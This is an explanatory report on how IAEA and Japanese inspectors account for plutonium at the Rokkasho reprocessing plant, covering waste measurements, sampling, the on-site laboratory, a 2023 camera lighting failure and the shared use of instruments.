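The hulls, or leftover tubing, still carry traces of plutonium. Inspectors can't easily count the plutonium's neutrons because curium-244, which also forms in the reactor, emits far more. One gram of curium-244 emits about 11 million neutrons a second, more than 10,000 times as many as a gram of plutonium from spent fuel.

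Inspectors therefore measure the curium and use it to estimate the plutonium:

1. The on-site laboratory measures the ratio of plutonium to curium in a sample from the input accountancy tank.
2. Neutron counters measure how many neutrons come from a drum of hulls, which gives the amount of curium.
3. Inspectors multiply the amount of curium by the ratio.

Suppose a tonne of fuel contains 10 kg of plutonium and 25 grams of curium-244, a ratio of 400 to 1. A drum that emits 550,000 neutrons a second contains 0.05 grams of curium, and therefore about 20 grams of plutonium.

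This works only if the ratio of plutonium to curium is the same on the hulls as in the tank. Rokkasho's system assumes that the ratios are similar, but Ehinger and Johnson note in discussing Tokai that specialists still debated this. They could differ because curium builds up faster than plutonium as fuel is used, so the lightly used ends of a rod contain more plutonium per gram of curium than the middle. Particles that resist the acid may also be unusually rich in plutonium. If the true ratio on the hulls were 500 to 1, the drum in the example would contain 25 grams of plutonium.

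A five-gram error is trivial in one drum, but it could repeat in every drum. At Tokai, about 0.17 percent of the plutonium stayed on the hulls. At full capacity, the same share at Rokkasho would be about 14 kg a year, and an error of this size would leave more than 3 kg out of the accounts.

JNFL's own instrument for the hulls uses an active method, which exposes the drum to neutrons and measures the response. The two have different weaknesses, so inspectors can be more confident in the result if both methods agree. Three more combined cameras and detectors follow the drums and record their numbers.

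The plant melts its most radioactive waste into glass, and inspectors use curium there too. But they need a new ratio of plutonium to curium, because solvent extraction removes nearly all the plutonium and leaves the curium behind. If it removed 99.8 percent of the plutonium in the example, the waste from a tonne of fuel would contain 20 grams of plutonium and 25 grams of curium, and the ratio would fall from 400 to 0.8.

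Inspectors must therefore know the ratio in the waste that goes into the glass. If somebody added a kilogram of purified plutonium after the laboratory had taken its sample, the neutron count would rise by less than half a percent. The instrument would still indicate about 20 grams. To rule this out, inspectors have to rely on the tank records and on sampling at the right point. (Inspectors who estimated an AI data center's computation from its electricity use would also depend on a ratio that could change.)

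A mistake here could be permanent, because the IAEA can end safeguards on plutonium in glass, which is practically irretrievable. The instrument therefore also checks that the canister contains glass. Two of its detectors respond mainly to slow neutrons and a third to fast ones. Water slows neutrons, so a canister of liquid would produce more slow ones than a canister of glass. The detectors are positioned so that their readings also show whether the canister is full.

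Cameras and radiation detectors along the route help inspectors confirm that JNFL doesn't send the same canister through twice. Otherwise, JNFL could write off the same plutonium twice and divert an equal amount from elsewhere in the plant.

Waste that is less radioactive goes into crates and drums. For some crates, inspectors use a curium ratio that JNFL supplies for the building the waste came from. This is less reliable, because a crate may differ from the average for its building. Waste from the powder-making area contains purified plutonium and essentially no curium, so inspectors measure the plutonium's own neutrons or gamma rays. They remeasure a random selection of these items in person. A gamma measurement takes about 15 minutes and should detect less than a gram of plutonium in a drum.

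### Powder in the glove boxes

Some of the MOX powder sticks to the equipment inside the glove boxes, as it did at the fuel factory in Tokai. At Rokkasho, 142 neutron detectors on the outside of the boxes continuously monitor the powder.

Each detector also picks up neutrons from neighboring boxes, so a computer has to work out how much plutonium is in each box. Suppose there are two boxes, each with one detector. A kilogram of plutonium adds 10 counts a second to the detector on its own box and 2 to the detector on the other. If the detectors record 54 and 30 counts a second, the first box must hold 5 kg and the second 2 kg. The calculation for 142 detectors is larger but uses the same idea.

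Inspectors use the results to estimate the plutonium in the glove boxes for each interim inventory check, to follow the powder and see whether JNFL is operating as declared, and to check how much remains after the yearly cleanout. The last use directly addresses the problem at Tokai, but Ehinger and Johnson don't give the uncertainty of Rokkasho's system.

The calculation can be wrong if the powder is damper or in a different place than expected. It also depends on the mix of plutonium isotopes (forms of plutonium with different atomic weights), which emit neutrons at very different rates. Inspectors take the mix from analyses of the solution that went into the process. During the tests with spent fuel, they adjusted the system's calibration by comparing its readings with known amounts of plutonium in the glove boxes.

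Separate detectors cover the area where JNFL temporarily stores containers of powder. They use coincidence counting, which picks out neutrons that arrive almost together. When a plutonium nucleus splits by itself, it usually releases several neutrons at once, while many other reactions release only one. Inspectors can use the pattern of detected neutrons to estimate how many containers are present and how much plutonium they hold.

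### The canister check

The finished powder goes into cans, and three cans go into each canister. This is the last good opportunity to measure the plutonium before it goes into storage, so inspectors combine several measurements:

| Measurement | What inspectors learn | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, before and after filling | How much material JNFL added | Another powder of the same weight |
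| Neutrons that arrive together | How much of certain plutonium isotopes the canister holds | Moisture, or a false isotope mix |
| Gamma rays from each can | Whether the declared isotope mix is correct | Powder deep in the can, because gamma rays from the outer layers dominate |
| Camera image | The canister's number | A copied number |

The measurements compensate for each other's weaknesses. If JNFL replaced some of the powder with uranium oxide, the weight could be right, but the neutron count would be too low. The scale is accurate to better than 0.042 percent, so removing powder without replacing it would also be difficult to hide.

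The isotope mix matters because the neutron counter responds mainly to plutonium-240 and a few other isotopes. If the counter indicates 3 kg of plutonium-240 and that isotope makes up 25 percent of the plutonium, the canister holds 12 kg of plutonium in total. At 30 percent, it holds only 10 kg. An operator who declared 25 percent when the true figure was 30 could therefore hide that 2 kg was missing. Three gamma detectors, one facing each can, check for such a false declaration.

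The counter has two rings of neutron detectors, with different amounts of material around them to slow the neutrons. Moisture changes the two rings' readings by different amounts, so inspectors can estimate its effect and correct for it.

### Two layers of surveillance

After inspectors measure a canister, they need to know that nobody has opened or replaced it. Neutron detectors and eight cameras track it along the two routes to the storage area. There, inspectors use two independent systems to protect the same material, an arrangement the IAEA calls dual containment and surveillance.

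In the first system, two cameras overlook the storage pits. The second system covers the entrances and exits, with neutron detectors at the entrance hatch, the unloading position and the personnel door, and a metal seal on the back door. It also has a camera, triggered by a switch on the rail or hatch, that records the number of each arriving canister.

With two systems, inspectors can use one to cover a gap in the other's record that could otherwise force them to measure the canisters again. If each system had a 1 in 20 chance of missing a removal, and the failures were independent, the chance that both would miss it would be 1 in 400. The second system adds much less protection if a single fault, such as the failure of a shared power supply, can disable both.

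Different kinds of equipment are less likely to fail for the same reason. Neutron detectors work in the dark, when cameras can't. A thief could hide the neutrons with heavy shielding, but the cameras should show the shielding. Combining the two lets inspectors reduce or even eliminate repeat measurements in the store. At Rokkasho's uranium store, inspectors also combine methods, using four cameras along with seals that they attach when a storage bay is full or no longer in use.

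Ehinger and Johnson concluded that Rokkasho relied too much on cameras. Inspectors needed a great deal of time to review the images, even with better software. Cameras also need light, which the operator supplies at Rokkasho. Ehinger and Johnson thought designers could have developed more creative automatic devices for many of the places that were difficult to monitor. A neutron detector at a door, for example, produces a number that a computer can compare with a threshold.

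### The lighting failure of January 2023

On January 28, 2023, one of the plant's two feeding cells went completely dark for about two hours, and the inspectors' cameras there could not record anything useful. JNFL had switched off eight of the cell's 11 lamps for electrical maintenance and had told the IAEA and the Japanese authorities that the cell would be partly dark. The other three lamps were on a backup supply and were supposed to stay on, but all three had burned out, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

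JNFL had connected those lamps to the backup supply to prevent this. A lightning strike had blacked out the feeding cells in August 2014, and electrical maintenance did so again in September. In 2015 the IAEA asked for lighting that would survive a power failure. A test showed that one lamp was enough for the cameras, so three should have been more than enough.

JNFL's March 2023 report shows how that margin disappeared. The first of the three lamps burned out in October 2017, before JNFL had connected it to the backup supply. The second failed in 2018 and the third in 2021. The manufacturer had stopped making the bulbs, and JNFL couldn't buy enough spares. Its maintenance staff knew about the failures but thought the remaining lamps gave enough light for their own work, and they didn't tell the section responsible for safeguards. Before the maintenance in 2023, staff confirmed that the backup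 supply had power, but nobody checked whether its lamps were lit.

Japanese inspectors then missed that one of the two feeding cells had gone completely dark. The NMCC's *日本原燃株式会社再処理工場前処理建屋燃料供給セルA系におけるセル内照明の全消灯の発見及び原子力規制委員会への報告に関する遅れについて* (2023), its report on the incident, explains that two inspectors reviewed the recordings on January 30. They noticed that most of the images were dark and compared them with JNFL's notice that both cells would stay partly lit. The lead inspector saw two lit images and assumed that one came from each cell, but both came from the cell where one backup lamp still worked. Each cell had two cameras, so there should have been four lit images. The camera numbers on the screen didn't indicate location, and the busy inspector hadn't checked them against a map.

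The IAEA raised the problem on February 9, 12 days after the blackout. JNFL found the cause that day and reported that there had been no fuel in the cell and that the crane's records showed no fuel movements. This is reassuring, but the records are JNFL's own, and the cameras are there to check JNFL.

The feeding cells also have neutron detectors, which don't need light. If they were working, they should have registered any fuel that passed. The IAEA still warned that inspectors might have to re-verify the fuel in the storage pond, as they had after a blackout in 2014. The feeding cell is one of the ways out of the pond, so a two-hour gap there could cast doubt on what was in the pond.

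On February 22, the Nuclear Regulation Authority's staff proposed ordering JNFL to investigate and report within a month. JNFL met the deadline, but in April the staff found the report inadequate because it didn't make clear who was responsible for the lamps or whether JNFL had enough people for the work. The staff did accept the NMCC's changes, which included adding a labeled camera map to the review instructions and having both inspectors compare the images with JNFL's notices.

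In its second report, in February 2024, JNFL also blamed low awareness of safeguards and too little involvement by senior management. It admitted that it had missed an earlier warning. After a seal on inspection equipment was damaged in 2020, JNFL had begun assessing the risks of work near such equipment and seals, but it hadn't included the lighting and power the equipment needed.

JNFL replaced the three bulbs, added three people to the safeguards section and planned to install longer-lasting LED lamps by fiscal 2027. It also planned to give the other camera-monitored areas lighting that would stay on during a power failure. In March 2024, the regulator's staff judged the analysis and remedies adequate and planned to check through inspections that JNFL carried out the remedies.

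## Taking samples and analyzing them on site

Rokkasho's tank gauges can't provide the concentration of plutonium, as Johnson and Ehinger note, so inspectors also need samples for laboratory analysis.

The recommended sample of dissolved fuel is two portions of one milliliter each. Inspectors use it to assess a batch of thousands of liters, so if somebody diluted the sample by 1 percent, the figure for the whole batch would be 1 percent too low. The sample therefore needs protection from the moment it leaves the tank.

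### One sample's journey

JNFL first has to mix the liquid in the tank thoroughly. Franssen, Islam and colleagues (1992) explain in *Maintaining Continuity of Knowledge on Safeguards Samples* that an operator mixes for a time established during commissioning, and that repeated density readings can confirm that the liquid is uniform. The operator then rinses the sampling line with liquid from the same tank to flush out any remains of the previous batch.

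Ehinger and Johnson describe the equipment that takes over from there:

1. The IAEA prepares a sampling plan, and inspectors give JNFL a schedule.
2. A feeding machine reserved for inspectors holds empty plastic vials. The air has already been pumped out of each vial, which travels inside a protective cartridge.
3. On JNFL's command, the machine sends a vial through an aluminum tube at about 20 meters a second. Switches along the tube direct it to one of 23 sampling benches in six buildings.
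4. Each bench can serve up to 24 vessels, with a separate needle for each. The needle pierces the vial's seal, and the vacuum draws in the solution.
5. The vial returns through the tubes to the inspectors' laboratory.

JNFL owns this network and also uses it for its own samples. The IAEA therefore added an authentication system to assure inspectors that a sample comes from the stated tank and that nobody has changed or replaced it. Inspectors own and control the system's passage detectors, which record when a vial passes and how long it takes to travel between the feeding machine, the bench and the laboratory.

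After a test at its own laboratory in 1990, the IAEA concluded that inspectors must guard against interference at every stage, from drawing a sample to preparing it for analysis. Franssen and colleagues note that somebody could contaminate the empty vial, divert the full one on its way, alter it while it waits, or tamper with the glassware, chemicals or scales in the laboratory.

At Rokkasho, inspectors can combine several checks:

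| Check | What it helps to rule out | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors control the empty vials | Somebody contaminated a vial in advance | Tampering after the vial leaves |
| Detectors track the vial's route | The vial went to the wrong bench or to JNFL's laboratory | The right bench supplied the wrong liquid |
| Detectors time the journey | The vial stopped or took a detour | A delay too short to notice |
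| Inspectors compare the sample's density with the tank's | Somebody diluted the sample or took it from another tank | Another liquid had the same density |
| Inspectors review the tank's record | JNFL sampled a badly mixed tank | The fault was in the sampling line |

Suppose a vial has to travel through 600 meters of tubing from a bench to the laboratory, which should take about 30 seconds. If it takes 90 seconds, it may only have jammed, but inspectors can no longer assume that nobody touched it, and they can ask for another sample.

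The density check works similarly. If the solution in the tank has a density of 1.400 kg per liter and somebody adds 1 percent water to the sample, the sample's density falls to 1.396. Each density measurement has an uncertainty of about 0.001 kg per liter according to the IAEA's 2022 target values, so inspectors would usually notice the difference.

The passage detectors can't register what happens before the liquid reaches the needle, so somebody could, in principle, connect the needle to a different source. Ehinger and Johnson say the authentication system is also meant to confirm that each sampling point is still connected to its declared bench, but they don't explain how. Inspectors also checked the pipes during construction, and a false source would have to match the density of each new batch.

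### The laboratory

The on-site laboratory opened on December 20, 2004, according to the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), more than a year before JNFL began testing the plant with spent fuel. It occupies part of JNFL's analysis building and has three floors of equipment, including hot cells, shielded chambers where staff handle highly radioactive samples by remote control. The European Union's research center helped set up the laboratory and provides the analysts for similar ones at La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain (CORDIS's *JRC's onsite nuclear safety labs mark 10th anniversary*).

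Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority now owns the laboratory. The NMCC manages the laboratory's safety and shares the equipment with the IAEA, which supplies its own scientists. In 2010, the NMCC had 18 analysts there, compared with 13 at its Tokai laboratory, which handles samples from the rest of the country (Naito 2010, *The Role of NMCC in Japanese SSAC*).

The NMCC, which gets most of its money from the government, has a budget of 4.1 billion yen for fiscal 2026, including 3.48 billion for inspections and analysis throughout Japan. Ehinger and Johnson recommend agreeing early on who will run and pay for a shared laboratory.

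In 2012, the laboratory received about 80 samples a year and expected to handle 350 once the plant was fully operational, according to an IAEA (2012) fact sheet. If the plant runs 200 days a year, 350 samples is fewer than two per operating day.

### Measuring plutonium with X-rays

The laboratory has two main instruments for measuring plutonium in dissolved fuel. The quicker one is the hybrid K-edge densitometer, which sends X-rays through the solution. Uranium absorbs X-rays much more strongly above a certain energy, called its K-edge, so the size of the drop in transmitted X-rays at that energy indicates how much uranium is in the solution.

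The X-rays also cause uranium and plutonium atoms to emit their own X-rays, at slightly different energies. Analysts compare the two signals to get the ratio of uranium to plutonium. If the solution contains 200 grams of uranium per liter and 100 times as much uranium as plutonium, it contains 2 grams of plutonium per liter.

A full measurement consists of three runs and takes 50 minutes to two and a half hours. The target uncertainty is 0.28 percent for uranium but 0.94 percent for plutonium, whose signal is much weaker. Japan's support program for the IAEA still lists a task to improve and validate the technique, according to the Nuclear Material Control Center.

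### Measuring plutonium with a tracer

Isotope dilution mass spectrometry is slower but more accurate. Analysts add a precisely known amount of one isotope, called a spike, to a weighed portion of the sample. They then measure how much the spike has changed the mix of isotopes.

Suppose a sample has 43 atoms of plutonium-240 for every 100 of plutonium-239, a ratio typical of heavily used fuel. Analysts add 2 milligrams of pure plutonium-239 and find that the ratio has fallen by half, to 21.5 per 100. The added plutonium must have doubled the amount of plutonium-239, so the sample originally contained 2 milligrams of it. Including the other isotopes, the sample contained about 3.3 milligrams of plutonium.

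Analysts measure the ratio with a mass spectrometer, which heats the sample until atoms evaporate and become electrically charged, accelerates them with a high voltage, and bends their paths with a magnet. The paths of heavier atoms bend less, so the isotopes separate. Once the spike has mixed completely with the sample, every drop has the same ratio, so losing some of the liquid afterward doesn't affect the result.

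The method takes a lot of work. For example, analysts normally have to separate uranium from plutonium chemically first, because uranium-238 and plutonium-238 have almost the same mass. In *Measurement of non-separated U/Pu samples*, Raptis, Duhamel and colleagues (2013) refined the procedures at Rokkasho for unseparated samples.

The European laboratories combine the two approaches. *The Euratom Safeguards On-Site Laboratories at the Reprocessing Plants* (Casteleyn, Duinslaeger and colleagues, 2010) reports that analysts there measure most samples with X-rays and other radiation. They use isotope dilution on only about 10 percent, to calibrate and check the faster instruments.

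### How much error remains

The target values show how errors build up at the input accountancy tank, where the plant's plutonium balance begins:

| Step | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the tank's volume | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Drawing the sample | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Measuring plutonium by isotope dilution in a hot cell | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Measuring plutonium with X-rays | 0.8% | 0.5% |

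The random errors mostly cancel over a year, but the systematic ones don't. With isotope dilution, the systematic errors combine to 0.3 percent if they are independent. On 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that is 24 kg, or three significant quantities. With X-rays alone, the error would be about 44 kg. These figures cover only the input, and the measurements of product, waste and inventory add more errors.

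Better laboratory work can remove only part of this. Casteleyn and colleagues say the European laboratories improved their accuracy from about 1 percent to better than 0.1 percent. But if analysts at Rokkasho cut the systematic error of isotope dilution from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, the total would fall only from 24 kg to about 20 kg. Most of the rest comes from drawing the sample. Air lifts the liquid up the sampling line, and some water evaporates on the way, so the sample is slightly richer in plutonium than the liquid in the tank.

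### The alternative of shipping samples to Austria

Without the on-site laboratory, inspectors would have to send samples to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Franssen and colleagues describe how this worked at older plants. The operator's laboratory diluted each sample, added a spike and dried a small portion, which could take from 15 minutes to several hours. An inspector had to watch, in person or by video. The dried samples then waited in a safe, sometimes for weeks, until there were enough for a shipment and the paperwork was ready. Samples reached Austria anywhere from a few days to months after they were drawn.

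At Rokkasho, a sample can reach the inspectors' laboratory soon after it leaves the tank. Ehinger and Johnson say the results are as good as those from Seibersdorf. Analysts can also work with larger samples, because nobody has to dry and fly them. They can return the leftover liquid to the plant instead of disposing of it as waste. The IAEA saves on shipping, and JNFL saves on preparation and paperwork. JNFL also handles the inspectors' samples less, which leaves fewer opportunities for accidents or tampering.

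But Seibersdorf has the advantage that samples arrive in containers with anonymous bar codes, so the scientists there, unlike the analysts at Rokkasho, don't know which country's material they are measuring.

### Two authorities in one laboratory

Ehinger and Johnson list what the IAEA and Japan need in order to reach separate conclusions in a shared laboratory. Each side must be able to show that nobody has tampered with its samples and analyses. The measuring systems and software must be controlled, and there must be rules about which data the IAEA shares with the Japanese government.

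JNFL normally has to declare its own result before it or the government sees the IAEA's, because otherwise JNFL could adjust its declaration to match. That order is harder to guarantee when the government's analysts work in the same rooms as the IAEA's.

It isn't entirely clear how separate the measurements are. Although the NMCC describes the analyses as independent, the Nuclear Regulation Authority says that the two sides analyze samples "jointly or independently" and then evaluate the data separately. If both sides evaluate the same measurement, each can interpret it for itself, but a rigged instrument or program would mislead them both.

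To guard against faulty instruments, the NMCC planned to test the equipment with IAEA staff before the on-site laboratory opened, according to *The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP* (2004). Since 2008, the laboratory has also taken part in more comparisons with other laboratories in Japan and abroad. *Continuous Analytical Performances Monitoring at the On Site Laboratory* (Duhamel, Decaillon and colleagues, 2014) describes how staff use the results to estimate random, systematic and long-term errors.

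These comparisons should expose a badly calibrated instrument. They are weaker evidence against deliberate tampering, because somebody could leave the test samples alone and alter only the real ones. The IAEA could guard against that by splitting a few real samples and sending half of each to Seibersdorf. (A verification cluster in an AI data center, where inspectors rerun samples of its work on their own computers, would need similar protection.)

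### Checking JNFL's laboratory

JNFL's laboratory analyzes thousands of samples, many more than the inspectors do, to control the process and keep the plutonium accounts. Inspectors analyze only some of the same material, so they also need to know whether JNFL's other results are reliable.

The NMCC statistically compares JNFL's declared values with its own results. In the earlier example, JNFL declared 1.8 grams of plutonium per liter instead of 1.9, a difference of about 5 percent. If both sides use isotope dilution on separate samples, the difference between their results has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percent, counting both random and systematic errors. The false declaration would therefore be unmistakable. Even if the inspectors used X-rays, the standard deviation would be only about 1.1 percent.

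A false declaration only 0.3 percent too low would be far harder to recognize. Repeated in every batch, it would hide 24 kg of plutonium a year. The comparison also can't reveal an error that both sides share. JNFL and the inspectors use the same sampling network, so evaporation in the lines could affect both samples equally.

Since 2012, the IAEA and the Japanese authorities have reviewed how JNFL does its analyses. *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Sato, Toervenyi and colleagues, 2014) describes several of these reviews. The reviewers check whether JNFL has kept its earlier promises, read its quality documents, watch demonstrations, and look at how its results compare with those of other laboratories, then recommend improvements. The Nuclear Regulation Authority says these checks will continue after the plant starts commercial operation.

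The reviews should improve JNFL's accuracy, and smaller measurement errors make a diversion harder to hide. But JNFL takes part in the reviews, and its staff know when they are demonstrating a method. The reviews are therefore better evidence that JNFL can measure plutonium correctly than that it always reports what it finds.

### Fixed schedules and slow results

Ehinger and Johnson consider Rokkasho's sampling system far better than any before it, but they call it a definite handicap for random, short-notice sampling. The system can draw from only a few vessels at once, which is one reason for the ten-day inventory checks. Inspectors also have to schedule samples well in advance.

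An operator who knows in advance which batches inspectors will sample could make false declarations about the others. In the example of the batch declared at 1.8 grams per liter, JNFL would need 16 false declarations to hide a significant quantity. If inspectors checked one batch in ten at random, they would have an 81 percent chance of checking at least one of the 16. That chance could fall to zero if JNFL knew the schedule before making its declarations. One remedy would be for inspectors to draw a sample from every batch and choose which samples to analyze only after JNFL's declaration.

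The results also arrive slowly compared with the pace of the process. At full capacity, 8 kg of plutonium passes through the plant about every five hours. An X-ray measurement can take half that time, and isotope dilution takes more work. Sampling is fast enough for a one-month detection goal, but not for following the plutonium as it moves. Johnson and Ehinger recommend that future plants have instruments that take measurements inside the vessels.

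### If the laboratory closes

The inspectors have only one laboratory at the plant, and it depends on JNFL, the company they are inspecting, to run the sampling network and the building's ventilation. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the laboratory's safety documents in 2019 included a plan to stop contamination from spreading if JNFL's ventilation failed.

*Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2023), by JNFL employees Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai, discusses what would happen if the laboratory became unavailable while the plant was running. It rules out sending all the samples to other laboratories, because there would be too many and each would need too much preparation. JNFL instead decided to work with the IAEA and the Japanese authorities to analyze the inspectors' samples in its own laboratory.

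This would keep results coming, but inspectors would be testing JNFL's declarations in JNFL's own laboratory. Kikuchi and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory wasn't designed for this and that authenticating the samples and analytical procedures would be difficult. Inspectors would probably have to bring their own spikes and reference materials and watch each whole analysis, much as they did before they had a laboratory at the plant.

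The backup laboratory may also fail at the same time as the original. According to JNFL's 2006 paper, the inspectors' laboratory is in a corner of JNFL's analysis building. A fire or a long ventilation failure in that building could close both laboratories. JNFL might then have to stop the plant, or the IAEA would have to accept a gap in its measurements until the building reopened.

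## Sharing instruments between parties that must reach independent conclusions

The IAEA shares the laboratory at Rokkasho with the people it is checking. It also shares most of the plant's detectors, cameras and gauges with the Japanese authorities, and some of them with JNFL as well. The IAEA calls this joint use.

Sharing should save money and space. A crowded process building may not have room for three sets of instruments in the same place, and fewer instruments mean less radiation exposure for the people who maintain them. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) adds that the IAEA can sometimes get data from the operator's equipment that it couldn't get with its own. The IAEA's standard agreement with states also requires it to make full use of a state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

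But the IAEA may one day have to report publicly that JNFL's figures are false and that the Japanese government is helping to hide this. The agency would have to prove it with readings from instruments that JNFL or the government helped to buy, install or maintain.

### Four arrangements at Rokkasho

Ehinger and Johnson list 18 systems at the plant, not counting software, and some of them include dozens of devices. They fall into four groups:

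| Who uses the data | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA only | 1 | Portable equipment for checking uranium bottles |
| IAEA and Japanese authorities | 12 | The counter for canisters of finished powder |
| IAEA, Japanese authorities and JNFL | 4 | The neutron detectors on the glove boxes |
| All three, with a signal split from JNFL's sensor | 1 | The gauges on 80 process tanks |

Every system that measures plutonium is shared. The IAEA works alone only on the bottles of uranium oxide. An inspector chooses bottles at random, weighs them and measures their enrichment with standard portable equipment, though JNFL still moves the bottles and supplies the rack that holds them.

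The IAEA and the Japanese inspectors share one counter and scale for the canisters of finished powder. They also share the high-accuracy gauges on the 12 most important tanks.

All three parties use the 142 neutron detectors on the glove boxes. According to the IAEA's 2019 design guide, JNFL uses them to help work out how much plutonium to declare, and inspectors use them to check that declaration. If the detectors read 2 percent low, the declaration and the check could both be 2 percent low and still agree. The calibration with known amounts of plutonium is therefore especially important.

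The IAEA has the least control over the data from the 80 less important tanks, because anything that goes wrong inside one of JNFL's sensors happens before the signal splits.

### Protecting shared data

Ehinger and Johnson name three things that the IAEA has to rule out when it shares an instrument:

- Somebody alters, removes or replaces the data.
- The operator sees the inspectors' results and adjusts its declaration to match.
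- The state uses its knowledge of the equipment and data to help the operator defeat the safeguards or get through an investigation.

How much protection an instrument needs depends on how capable a cheater might be. Tolk and Zendel describe the adversary that the IAEA assumes when it tests equipment. It knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, and it probably has a copy to practice on. It can make an exact counterfeit of any enclosure it damages, and it may know of unpublished software flaws. A government could have all these abilities, though few criminals would.

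To stop such an adversary from altering data, the IAEA combines physical protection with cryptography:

1. The detector and its electronics sit inside a tamper-indicating enclosure, a sealed box that nobody should be able to open without leaving a trace.
2. Protective conduit encloses any exposed cable between them, because somebody could otherwise change the signal on its way.
3. The electronics add a digital signature, a code calculated from the reading and a secret key. If somebody later changes even one digit of the reading, the code no longer matches.
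4. The inspectors' computer checks the signature and whether the reading comes from the right period. If the other parties aren't supposed to see the data yet, the electronics also encrypt it.

Ehinger and Johnson want this to provide as much assurance as banks and intelligence services expect for their own sensitive information.

A valid signature shows that a reading came from the right detector, but not that the detector was measuring the right thing. Somebody could put shielding or another neutron source nearby and produce a correctly signed false reading. Inspectors therefore also compare related data, such as the levels in neighboring tanks. They can test cables and gauges with portable equipment, and visit or take samples at short notice.

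Inspectors can also use surprise to check an instrument that the operator owns. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's panel discussion *The Evolution of Technical Verification Methods in International Safeguards* (2009), former IAEA specialist Erwin Kuhn describes this check for X-ray instruments that measure uranium and plutonium in samples. Inspectors send some of the same samples to a safeguards laboratory, but they announce which ones only after the operator has declared its results. An operator who had rigged the instrument couldn't know in advance which false readings the laboratory would check.

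Guarding against the state is more awkward, because its inspectors have a legitimate reason to use the equipment. Under the IAEA's policy, shared equipment stays under an IAEA seal or a common seal, and the other party can open it only when the IAEA is present. The IAEA must approve and install every software update. Each arrangement also needs an analysis of its weaknesses and the approval of the IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards.

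Even the timing of data can help someone cheat. A state that receives readings in real time knows when a detector has failed and could move material then. If a motion sensor triggers a camera, someone who can tell when the camera is triggered could learn by trial and error how to move without setting off the sensor. Tolk and Zendel therefore want designers to disguise the trigger signal.

The IAEA's partners often find these restrictions frustrating and ask why the agency doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that such trust would often let the partners alter the equipment or data, and the IAEA's conclusions would then no longer be independent. They also say that "I don't know" is the only valid answer when somebody asks whether anyone has ever tampered with poorly protected equipment.

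### Why the operator has to declare first

The IAEA protects itself against tailored declarations mainly by having JNFL declare first. JNFL and the Japanese government normally see the inspectors' measurements only afterward, and the same order applies in the laboratory.

Suppose the input tank contains 9.50 kg of plutonium and JNFL knows this, but the inspectors' measurement comes out slightly low, at 9.47 kg. If JNFL saw that result first, it could declare 9.47 kg too. The figures would agree, but 30 grams of plutonium would be unrecorded, and somebody could remove it later in the process without creating a shortfall. When the inspectors' result was too high, JNFL could declare the true amount.

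If JNFL has to declare first, it doesn't know which way the inspectors' error will go. It could still declare 0.3 percent too little, but if the inspectors' result were 0.3 percent too high, the gap would be 0.6 percent.

The rule gives less protection against a persistent error. If JNFL receives the inspectors' results after each declaration, it could notice across 50 batches that the results are always about 0.3 percent low. It could then lower its declarations by the same amount and hide about 24 kg of plutonium a year. One way to prevent this is to withhold some results permanently, and Tolk and Zendel warn the IAEA's partners that they might never see some of the data.

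The rule also puts a burden on the operator. JNFL's accounting system has to produce declarations quickly, because the inspectors' results can't be released until it does. According to Durst and colleagues, the IAEA's revised joint-use policy also meant that in some cases the operator couldn't use its own instruments in a timely manner. (An AI data center that used shared power meters to manage its cooling could have the same problem.)

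The rule can't apply strictly everywhere. JNFL can't run a tank without reading its gauge, so its control system receives the split signals directly. JNFL also needs the glove-box readings to prepare its declaration. In both cases, the company sees the data before it declares, so inspectors have to rely more on other checks.

### What sharing cost

Ehinger and Johnson write that most of the systems had little or no authentication in their original design, and that adding it later raised their total cost significantly. For example, workers had to fit tamper-indicating conduit after the original installation. Durst and colleagues report that the project also had to compromise on how much authentication it achieved.

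Ehinger and Johnson are probably too optimistic in believing that early consultation and proper testing for weaknesses would have prevented the expensive changes. By 2007, according to Durst and colleagues, the IAEA had recently made its authentication requirements stricter, and many designers weren't familiar with them. Earlier discussions could have prevented some of the changes, but designers couldn't have met requirements that didn't exist yet.

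The original plan was for inspectors to share JNFL's instrument for measuring plutonium in drums of waste from the powder-making area, but the cost of authenticating it was too high. Instead, they remeasure some of the drums with their own gamma detector, whose software can estimate the plutonium without relying on JNFL's figures for the mix of isotopes. This takes more of the inspectors' time and wouldn't be possible for a tank in a closed cell, but it gives them a measurement that doesn't depend on JNFL's instrument.

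The shared data network caused a different problem. Both sides supplied and maintained parts of it, so the IAEA had to develop a new way to collect, authenticate and encrypt the data. Durst and colleagues thought this method appeared effective, but the network's design severely limited how the IAEA could interact with its instruments. Somebody had to go to the equipment for many tasks that staff could otherwise have done remotely.

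Remote maintenance is hard to secure because an intruder may be able to use the same connection a technician uses to change an instrument's settings. The IAEA's 2019 guide suggests that inspectors may need a separate data network. It also recommends minimizing physical connections between the inspectors' and operator's systems, so that neither side can interfere with the other's.

### Whether to share at all

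After this experience, Ehinger and Johnson strongly recommended that the IAEA, the state and the operator each have their own instruments wherever possible. They thought it might even have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the equipment at Rokkasho. They were well placed to judge, but they gave no cost figures for either option.

Ehinger and Johnson's advice seems to reverse LASCAR's, but it isn't entirely clear what LASCAR recommended. Their list of its recommendations puts independent equipment first, but elsewhere they write that LASCAR favored joint use, preferably of the operator's systems. If the list is right, LASCAR also preferred independent equipment but underestimated the cost of sharing.

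Ehinger and Johnson also accept that a plant's physical constraints make some sharing unavoidable. The IAEA's guide recommends considering the costs to all parties over an instrument's whole life, because the party that saves money on the purchase may not be the one that pays for maintenance.

Durst and colleagues proposed instead that the IAEA reserve its strict rules for the most important instruments and relax them for the many ordinary plant sensors. Inspectors could then use far more information about how a plant was running, including the flow of nonradioactive chemicals, without imposing the full burden of authentication on the operator.

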